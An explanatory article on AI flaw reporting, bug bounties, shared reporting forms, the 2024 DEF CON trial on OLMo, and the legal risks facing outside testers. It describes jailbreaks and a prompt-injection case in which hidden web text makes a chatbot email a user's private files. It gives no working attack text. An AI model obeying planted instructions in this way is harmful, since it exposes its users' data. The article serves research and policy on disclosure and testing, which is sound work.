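# Global Policy and Open-Source Infrastructure for AI Flaw Reporting and Third-Party Testing

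## What is an AI flaw, and how does it differ from a software bug?

AI flaw reporting means telling the people responsible for an AI system about a fault in it, so that they can correct it or warn others. Third-party testing is the search for such faults by people outside the organization that built the system. Both mainly concern general-purpose AI models (such as the large language models behind chatbots), which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The organization that trains such a model and releases it, or sells access to it, is its developer. Developers test their models before release, but they cannot foresee every setting where customers will use them, and academics, security researchers and ordinary users keep finding faults afterwards.

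Makers of ordinary software have also long depended on outsiders to find faults. Over about thirty years, they and outside researchers settled on a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a fault privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after they have had time to act. Most proposals for reporting AI flaws start from this routine, though it only partly applies to AI.

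### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Security engineers, safety engineers and AI researchers use overlapping words for what goes wrong. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind a shared reporting form, distinguish four terms. In slightly simplified form, with a chatbot example for each, they are:

- Flaw: conditions or behavior that let an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An airline tells its chatbot to quote the published refund rules, and the chatbot regularly offers refunds that the rules exclude.
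- Vulnerability: a flaw that someone could exploit to break a system's security. A stranger types a carefully worded message, and the airline's chatbot displays another passenger's booking.
- Hazard: conditions that may lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A health chatbot gives the adult dose of a painkiller when parents ask about a small child.
- Incident: an event in the world in which harm, loss or a policy violation has happened. Lawyers use a chatbot for research and file court briefs that cite cases the chatbot made up.

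"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms, and one fault can fall under several. The wrong dose is both a flaw and a hazard. It leads to an incident if a child falls ill, and to a near miss if a parent reads the packet in time.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two real cases of such court briefs from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and points out that neither involved an attacker. Lawyers, clients and courts were harmed without anyone exploiting a vulnerability, so a reporting system that accepted only vulnerabilities would have had no place for a warning about invented case law. "Flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability", but the two have similar definitions. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles software vulnerabilities, defines them in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*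 as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Longpre and colleagues use almost the same wording for flaws, but extend the policy from security to safety and other unwanted effects.

### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can read other customers' invoices on a web shop by changing one digit in the page's address. The researcher confirms the fault with as little intrusion as possible, perhaps by opening a single invoice.

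The next step is a private report to the vendor, the company that makes the shop software. A well-prepared vendor has already published a disclosure policy that sets out where to send reports, what testing it permits and what a report should contain: a summary, a minimal demonstration and an estimate of the impact. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain suggest that vendors reply within a fixed period, such as two or three business days, and receive reports through a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or leak it.

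The vendor then triages the report by trying to reproduce the fault, checking whether it is already known, and ranking it against other reports. If the fault is real, it gets an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each known software vulnerability one number, such as CVE-2023-29374. Customers, security scanners and government agencies can all use that number to identify the same fault. The MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, manages the list, but organizations known as CVE Numbering Authorities issue most numbers. According to CERT/CC's *What is CVE?*, large vendors such as Microsoft and Red Hat usually number the faults in their own products, and CERT/CC numbers those in cases it coordinates.

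Meanwhile, the vendor's engineers write a fix. CISA advises them to let the researcher check it and to search the rest of the code for the same mistake. When the fix is ready, the vendor and researcher agree on a date and publish an advisory. It lists the affected versions, root cause, severity and remedy, and credits the researcher if they wish. Customers still have to install the fix, and until they do, attackers can also learn from the advisory.

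The routine gets harder when the fault is in a component that many vendors use. The researcher may not know who they all are, some will not answer, and their engineers work at different speeds. If one vendor publishes early, it exposes the customers of all the others. A neutral coordinator can pass the report to every affected party and help them agree when to publish. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. If a researcher and nine vendors all deal with one another directly, 45 pairs have to coordinate, while a coordinator needs only ten lines of contact. A coordinator can also check a report that a vendor has dismissed, write advice for users and mediate when the researcher and vendor disagree. It cannot remove the risk of a leak, which grows with every party that learns of the fault.

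### Why the process fits AI models imperfectly

CVE numbers go to weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading secret data, altering protected data or taking the service offline. Some faults in AI products easily meet that test because the product around the model is ordinary software. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when AI faults should receive CVE numbers. The working group that wrote it found that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

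Faults in a model's own behavior fit the CVE system less well. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, counted only two CVE numbers for machine learning. When researchers found a way to get malicious files past a machine-learning detector from the company Cylance, CERT/CC published a note on it, but the weakness never received a CVE number. A chatbot that treats one group of people worse than another would not qualify for one.

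#### Chance

The invoice fault appears every time someone changes the digit, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. People also expect some errors. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report that it missed one email is nearly useless to the vendor, but a report of a simple method that gets any email past it is valuable. Some outputs, however, are so bad that the developer would treat a single one as a flaw.

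Suppose a prompt produces a bad answer in 2% of tries. Someone who receives a report of the flaw and tries the prompt ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing the bad answer, and will probably conclude that the report was wrong. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires 149 tries (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, rounded up). The same chance requires 14 tries if the bad answer appears 20% of the time and 2,995 if it appears 0.1% of the time. A rare flaw can still matter, because a product that answers the question a million times a day with a 2% error rate gives 20,000 bad answers daily.

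A useful report therefore states how many bad outputs occurred in how many tries. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask for such figures, along with timestamps and steps to reproduce the flaw. The report must also state the settings, because the 2% holds only for a particular model version, set of hidden instructions from the product's maker, and degree of randomness. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version and how the tester reached the model, since one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. The tries must also be independent, so a tester should start a new conversation each time. If the randomness is set to zero, 149 repetitions of one prompt may provide little more information than a single try.

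A failure rate means little if the reporter counted only the failures. At a public trial of flaw reporting in 2024, McGregor and colleagues logged every prompt and output so that participants could not hide the attempts in which the model behaved well.

#### What counts as wrong

The same output may be a flaw in one AI model and normal in another, whereas nobody disputes that software should not show invoices to strangers. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with detailed documentation of what it should do, with an early model from the French company Mistral, which other companies were meant to adapt and add their own safeguards to. Offensive text from the Mistral model might not contradict anything its developer had said. Standards of harm also differ between countries and between users, and someone may have a good reason to ask for information that sounds dangerous.

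It also matters which part of a system the tester was testing. Many products combine a language model with a second model that screens for harmful requests. In the 2024 trial, the adjudicators discovered partway through that the screening model sent harmful requests back to the main model with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking them outright. The main model sometimes failed to follow that instruction. Participants could not see this arrangement, so they could not know which component had failed.

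#### Fixes that do not last

A programmer can usually find and change the line of code that exposed the invoices, but nobody can do that for a tendency spread across billions of trained numbers. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and they warn that a flaw absent from one version may return in the next. A fix is also hard to confirm when the bad answer is rare. If it still appeared 2% of the time, a run of 149 tries would miss it about one time in twenty. Developers also update hosted models without visibly changing the version, so the recipient of a report may be testing a different model from the one the reporter used.

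#### Flaws that many models share

A software vendor can check a list of its product's components for a faulty one. AI developers have no such list, yet their models often fail in the same way. Longpre and Appel call these flaws transferable, meaning that a flaw found in one model also affects others, often from other developers. The only way to find out which models a flaw affects is to test each one.

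Coordinators have begun to take on such cases. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) names seven developers that the center notified of weaknesses in their chatbots' safeguards. The only developer statement it includes is from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which disputes that the behavior was an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC had no agreed definition it could use to settle the dispute.

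### The proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues set out to supply one. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behavior beyond the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. This is narrower than the definition above because it ties every flaw to something the developer has declared. Developers would make this declaration in an extended version of the model card, which many already publish to describe a model.

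In their scheme, intent is a mission statement backed by measurable claims. On an image generator's card, the developer might promise pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. On a malware detector's card, the developer might promise a false alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.1 for customers above a certain size. Scope lists the system's limits, mainly known problems that the developer has no plan or ability to solve within the next year. The card covers the whole system, including screening models.

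A reporter then submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they violate the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim and decides whether the behavior breaks the stated intent and falls within scope. It may also reject the report if the samples are unrepresentative. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data from the developer before ruling. Accepted reports would go into a public list of Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on CVE. The samples would stay on file so the developer could rerun them on every later version.

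The 2024 trial tested much of this in practice. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. The organizers had deliberately given OLMo an overambitious model card, which claimed that it supported all common uses. Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Most reports were returned at the first stage of review, typically because they showed a single example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic problem. The adjudicators responded by offering $50 for an interesting single output and $500 for evidence of a pattern. They had to withdraw the $50 payment for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) when participants began to mass-produce them. One security engineer started with single prompts and found the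 rules frustrating, but kept talking to the panel and finished with $2,350. People from software security can evidently learn to produce statistical evidence, though in this case it took patient coaching in person.

Developers could define intent so narrowly that little counts as a flaw. In a mild example at DEF CON, a participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the panel responded by adding a line to the model card that disclaimed legal use. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes a repeat of the fake court citations much less likely among responsible users. That may be true of users who read model cards, but the model went on giving the same advice to everyone else.

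Cattell and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing a "common use" clause. Once a use passes a threshold, such as a set share of users, it comes within scope even if the developer never declared it. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful problem that remained out of scope. Both proposals are sensible, but the threshold is unspecified, and the developer usually holds the usage data. The trial also did not test the independent panel, since the people who decided on reports came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, with volunteers helping participants make their case.

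McGregor and colleagues suggest putting the burden on the developer, which would list the uses for which it has evidence of safety. Customers would treat all other uses as unsupported. A narrow model card would then hurt sales, because a developer that disclaims legal work will find it harder to sell to law firms. This depends on buyers reading the card and on advertisements matching it. Where that fails, the broader definition of a flaw helps somewhat, since it includes implied policies. A company that markets a chatbot as an assistant for everything has implied a good deal about what the chatbot should do, even if its model card doesn't mention it, though someone outside the company would have to judge how much.

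## What happens to a report of an AI flaw today?

Suppose two people find flaws in the same company's chatbot. A security researcher shows that hidden text on a web page can make the chatbot email a user's private files to a stranger. A pharmacist shows that the chatbot regularly gives parents the adult dose of a painkiller when they ask about small children. Most large developers run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. The researcher's report fits such a program well, but the pharmacist's usually does not and will probably go to a feedback form or a general inbox. Both could also report to a security coordinator or a public database, but these differ in which reports they accept and how they handle them.

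### Developers' own programs

Many companies that sell AI products have no channel for reporting flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 such companies up to August 2025 and found no channel at 96 of them. About 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% lacked a channel.

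Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and the flaws they accepted were mostly those that resemble ordinary security faults. Nine accepted reports of unauthorized access to data, and none excluded them. Ten accepted prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions an attacker has inserted into its input, and four excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Only one accepted hallucinations (facts the model makes up), and six excluded them.

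OpenAI now runs separate bounties for security, safety and biology. The security bounty covers vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November 2026 a critical vulnerability in a core product can earn up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses.

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty in March for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn in the news outlet Digit. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf), leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account bans. To qualify, a hijack must work at least half the time. At that rate, OpenAI's staff have a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five tries. The threshold makes reports quick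 to check, but it excludes some serious attacks. If 10,000 agents read a web page with planted text that works 10% of the time, about 1,000 will obey it.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the safety bounty. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The pharmacist could show the harm, but would struggle to name a discrete fix for a tendency spread across the whole model. OpenAI has used this criterion since at least 2023, when it excluded all model safety issues from its bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

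The biology bounty is private and pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing program and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides its programs in a similar way. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure program and moved all security reports to a paid one on HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies. Its rules from that month limit the bounty to infrastructure and code. Reports of jailbreaks, harmful outputs and hallucinations go to a separate email address, and the rules mention no payment for them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days. Researchers must wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else about a vulnerability, but they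 may report similar vulnerabilities to other companies.

The terms are stricter for people who apply to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. An earlier version offered up to $15,000 in 2024. Participants get free access to a model for testing and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement forbids them to reveal any jailbreak outside the program without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Read literally, the agreement prevents a participant whose jailbreak also works on OpenAI's models from warning OpenAI unless Anthropic agrees. People outside the program can report universal jailbreaks on biological threats through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page.

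Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in 2025, with one table of rewards for security and abuse problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* give different maximums, probably because only one figure includes bonuses. Both report that Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google asks people to report these content problems through each product's feedback function. But Longpre and colleagues, who looked at Google's form in January 2026, count three of its four categories of prompt attack as in scope. Google may be separating attacks that affect another user's account or data from those that only produce bad text.

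*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains why Google left jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounties. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who tries it, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a problem, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many of them. The biology bounties avoid much of this difficulty because judges can score jailbreaks against a fixed set of questions, and requiring a universal technique rules out most small variations. Google's reasons also apply poorly to the pharmacist's report, because the parents asked an ordinary question and the person at risk is a child who never used the chatbot.

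Piao and colleagues read versions of Microsoft's and Meta's policies only up to August 2025. By then, Microsoft had published a separate severity table for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample. Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved the same companies. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, the kind of flaw the companies are least likely to pay outsiders to report. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, since journalists can easily see a chatbot's offensive answer but may never hear of a data leak that a company quietly fixed. Even so, the bounties direct outsiders' effort away from a large share of the failures that reach the public.

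Bounty staff also have more reports to sort now. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that large technology companies complain that poorly researched AI-generated reports make real vulnerabilities harder to spot. These programs mainly cover ordinary software, but AI developers face the same problem. Anthropic's rules allow it to close theoretical reports written by AI, and they require a working demonstration with every submission.

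### Coordinators and public databases

Someone who does not want to deal with a developer alone can go to a coordinator. CERT/CC takes reports of vulnerabilities in any company's product, contacts the affected companies and can publish a note. CISA has a form for organizations that have suffered a security incident, especially in government and critical infrastructure, and helps them respond. MITRE's ATLAS project collects reports of attacks on AI systems to study attackers' methods. Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in AI models and coordinates between the reporter and the affected developers. The researcher with the hidden web text could use CERT/CC or 0DIN. The pharmacist has no vulnerability to report to CERT/CC, because the problem does not involve an attack.

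The public databases accept a wider range of problems, but their main purpose is to keep a record:

- The AI Incident Database collects AI failures that have appeared in the news. Journalists, researchers and other users submit them, and editors review and label each one. Piao and colleagues counted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024.
- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, publishes vulnerabilities and hazards that users submit, sorted into security, ethics and performance. The wrong painkiller dose would fit here even if no child had yet taken it.
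- AIAAIC, a repository run by independent researchers, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.
- The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks incidents and hazards through its own monitor. It has also written a common reporting framework. The public cannot yet submit reports through it, but some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally.

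Longpre and colleagues found no process at the AI Incident Database, AVID or AIAAIC for passing a report on to the companies affected. The pharmacist's warning could therefore be public in AVID without reaching the people who could change the chatbot.

### The 2026 survey of reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of these systems in the first extensive survey of them. They chose the most prominently discussed ones from developers, security organizations, incident databases and other bodies. When an organization had several forms, they sometimes included only some. They recorded each system's general features, such as its scope and whether it allowed anonymous reports, and then checked which of nearly 30 kinds of information it collected. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe.

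| System | Accepts | Fields: required / total | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 / 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 / 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 / 12–15 | No | No | No |
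| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 / 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 / 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 / 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 / 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 / 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 9 / 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
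| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 / 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 9 / 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 / 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a route to publication, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organizations. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS.

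The table describes the forms as they were between July 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced its form. The table also records what each organization says it does with reports. A "yes" under sharing means that a process exists, but Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors. The sample doesn't include Microsoft, Meta or any Chinese developer. Some of the survey's authors work for organizations in the table, and the team was designing its own shared form, FLARE-AI. That gave them an interest in finding fault with the existing forms, though anyone can check the counts of fields and options against the forms.

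They identified five problems:

- Finding the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and fewer still knew of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which adds to the confusion.
- Unclear scope and incompatible categories. A reporter has to work out which of Google's four kinds of prompt attack the company accepts. AIAAIC and the OECD each wrote their own list of harms, and the AI Incident Database uses another, so the same failure can get three different labels.
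- Missing details. Developers need the version and access route to reproduce a flaw, and for Claude also the mode (such as extended thinking), but most forms have a field only for the model's name.
- Little sharing between organizations. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each, with largely the same information. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, because that makes it more urgent, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask.
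- Too little guidance on illegal material. A tester who finds that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by saving the picture as evidence or attaching it to a report. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on its form, although Google directs such reports to a separate legal channel.

A longer form would collect more of the missing details, but it would also put reporters off. In the consultations, reporters wanted simplicity and recipients wanted enough information to act on. The pharmacist may know nothing about model versions or programming interfaces, and could give up on a form that requires both.

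### How a panel judged reports at DEF CON in 2024

The August 2024 trial on the open model OLMo still shows in unusual detail what happens after people submit a flaw report. The organizers put it together in three months and gave participants little guidance beyond three criteria: the flaw had to be significant, the evidence had to support it, and the behavior had to contradict the model's documentation. Participants tested OLMo and wrote up their findings on one company's platform, then discussed them with the panel through Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for companies.

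McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the panel, compare each of the 200 reports to a small scientific paper that needed its own peer review. To save time, the panel ran quick checks first and read in full only the reports that passed. Spot checks showed that in several reports the participant's argument did not match the data. Most reports concerned the content filter, since hackers enjoy getting past barriers. Far fewer people looked for harmless-looking answers that contradicted the documentation.

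The panel argued over how much to pay for single jailbreaks, and it also had to decide what counted as harmful. A question about a chemical might come from a student or a poisoner, and some pictures of religious figures are taboo in one country and celebrated in another. The panel looked up whether chemical formulas were dangerous and consulted legal experts who happened to be there. McGregor and colleagues expect that a company that serves a broader public would need many more specialists. They suggest that if a developer cannot judge reports about a use such as medical advice, it should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. That would be consistent, but few companies are likely to give up a profitable use just because they lack the staff to review complaints about it.

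Their other recommendations are easier to adopt. A reputation system would let a developer read reports from proven testers first. This would also help developers handle the large number of AI-generated reports they now receive, though reports from first-time reporters such as the pharmacist would be read last. Testers should be able to label outputs by hand as safe or unsafe, because the automatic scoring at the event caused more confusion than it resolved. A public list of accepted reports would show newcomers what a good report looks like and reduce duplicates.

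### How often reports lead to fixes

Writing for Google, Brown and Jaycox say the company received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year it offered rewards for them. About one in six, or roughly two dozen, led a product team to take some mitigating step, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. They do not break down the rest, which could include duplicates, mistakes, flaws outside the program's scope and real flaws that nobody could confirm. They acknowledge that staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video, and that they could not tell from a failed attempt whether the report was wrong.

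The figure is from December 2024, and a mitigation may make a flaw rarer without removing it. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives newer totals for reports and payments, but no fix rate. At an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That is very roughly $5,700 per report, compared with an average of about $360 in the first year of the AI rewards. Google evidently valued the Tokyo reports far more, but the payments don't show how many of the flaws it fixed.

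OpenAI's safety bounty announcement and Anthropic's bounty rules state what each company will accept, but not how many reports it has received or how many flaws it has fixed. The least is known about reports that the bounties don't cover. Google directs these to feedback buttons and Anthropic to an email address, while OpenAI has a content form with no route to publication. A pharmacist who used one of these channels could ask the chatbot about the dose again a month later, but a correct answer would not show whether anyone had read the report.

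## Can outsiders test AI models without legal risk?

To write a useful report, a pharmacist may have to ask a chatbot about children's doses many times, and a security researcher may have to make it leak a file. Developers' terms of service forbid some kinds of testing, and several laws may also apply. The most likely penalty is a banned account. Prosecution is a danger mainly for testers who access other people's data or generate images that are illegal to possess.

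### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account with a developer accepts its terms of service, which usually include a usage policy forbidding requests for things like malware or hate speech. A tester checking whether a chatbot will write malware has to ask it to, which breaks the contract and allows the developer to close the account or sue. The pharmacist's questions are ordinary and probably break no rule, unless a script sends them faster than the terms allow.

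Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI companies. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who investigated whether the image generator Midjourney plagiarized existing pictures. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept the subscription fees. Its terms warned that if a customer's deliberate infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

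The threat of a ban also affects what people study. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder tests, such as text instead of images, and showing their results only to close contacts. Much of the research used Meta's Llama 2, because its trained parameters are free to download and testers running a private copy have no account to lose. The discussions included only people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone who gave up the idea.

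### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and it lets victims sue. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as either kind of access, since the tester has a valid account and enters prompts the same way as other users.

Section *9-48.000* of the Department of Justice's manual, which was last updated in May 2022, tells federal prosecutors to "decline prosecution" when the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for security holes to extort the owner does not qualify.

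This definition covers the researcher with the hidden web text. It does not clearly cover the pharmacist, because no one has broken the chatbot's security when it gives a wrong dose. Another part of the policy is more useful for safety testing, because it says the department will not charge people merely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. The department considers instead whether they crossed a division created by code or configuration, such as the one between two users' accounts. A tester who asks forbidden questions from their own account has not crossed one. The security researcher can avoid crossing one by planting the hidden text for a second account of their own and stealing only their own files.

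But once a company has clearly revoked permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the tester received and understood, the department treats any further access as unauthorized. A clearly worded ban notice could have the same effect. Someone who opens a new account after a ban therefore runs a greater risk than someone who only broke the rules on their first account.

The policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. It also does not affect civil claims, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. A company that sues under the Act usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but it can count the cost of investigating what the tester did toward that amount.

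### The anti-circumvention rule

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Copyright also protects software, so AI researchers feared that getting past a chatbot's safeguards might count as circumvention. The Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions every three years, and one existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the round that began in 2023, a petitioner requested another for research into bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to "trustworthiness" research, which would cover discrimination and other harmful outputs.

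The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against an exemption for AI research, and the Librarian of Congress adopted that recommendation. The Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But supporters of the exemption had to prove that section 1201 itself was hindering the research, and the Office found that it was not. Most of the supporters' complaints were about how companies control their own services. A developer can ban a tester, change a model during a study or conceal which model is in use, even if copyright law permits the testing.

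The Office also concluded that the researchers' usual techniques probably don't violate section 1201:

- New accounts. A tester who signs up again after a ban logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention. Hacking the login system could be.
- Rate limits. A script that waits between requests is closer to obeying a limit than to evading it. Switching internet addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, though the Office had little evidence on this.
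- Jailbreaks. Safeguards do not work like a lock that needs a key, since an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. The Office had no evidence that a model processes a jailbreak differently from other text.

The supporters also had no example of research that section 1201 had stopped. One team had left Baidu's Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, but the team did not say that legal risk had deterred it. Southen had opened two more accounts after being banned and completed the project. The Office added that an exemption might do harm by implying that AI research it did not cover was illegal.

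The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits, but argued that a jailbreak circumvents a technical measure if it makes a model reveal hidden instructions that its developer trained it to keep secret. It also asked the Office to read the existing security exemption as covering some biased or discriminatory outputs. The Office declined, partly because no one had requested that change through the proper procedure. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Office's 2021 recommendation, so the department's policy leaves the same doubt about safety testing.

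The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Copyright Office's reasoning "actually good news", while HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says that it lowered the legal risk but did not fully protect testers. Both descriptions are fair, because a tester sued by a developer could cite the Office's analysis, but a court would not have to follow it. An exemption would have given firmer protection, though neither it nor the analysis would have stopped a developer from suspending a tester's account.

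The next round has begun. In October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The security exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Supporters of new or wider exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence, and any that are granted would apply from October 2027.

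### Material that is illegal to possess

The law is strictest on child sexual abuse material, which a tester may not be free to keep even as evidence. US federal law forbids possessing it, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child, and has no exception for research. It offers a narrow defense to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. That might protect a tester who came across such an image by accident, but not one who set out to measure how often a model produces them.

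British law allows a defense of "legitimate reason" for possessing child sexual abuse images but not for making them, and generating an image counts as making it. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized developers and child-protection organizations test whether models can generate such images. Independent testers would still need authorization.

The law on dangerous text is often less strict. In Britain, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offense, and that could include a chatbot's bomb-making instructions. But academic research and journalism can be a reasonable excuse.

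A developer cannot give anyone permission to break these laws. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to publish clear guidelines for testing models that may produce illegal content and, where appropriate, to protect responsible testers by statute.

### The safe harbor proposals

Developers could remove much of the legal risk themselves, except where testing involves a crime. The 2024 paper proposed two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

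The second commitment, which the paper calls a technical safe harbor, protects researchers' access. The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offers an appeal when it restricts one, and restores any it closed by mistake. Both commitments cover tests for any behavior that the usage policy forbids, whether or not it involves security.

In return, testers must meet conditions taken largely from software security:

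- Test only the systems that the developer has listed as open to testing.
- Report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal.
- Do not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the system, destroy data or spoil the service for other users.
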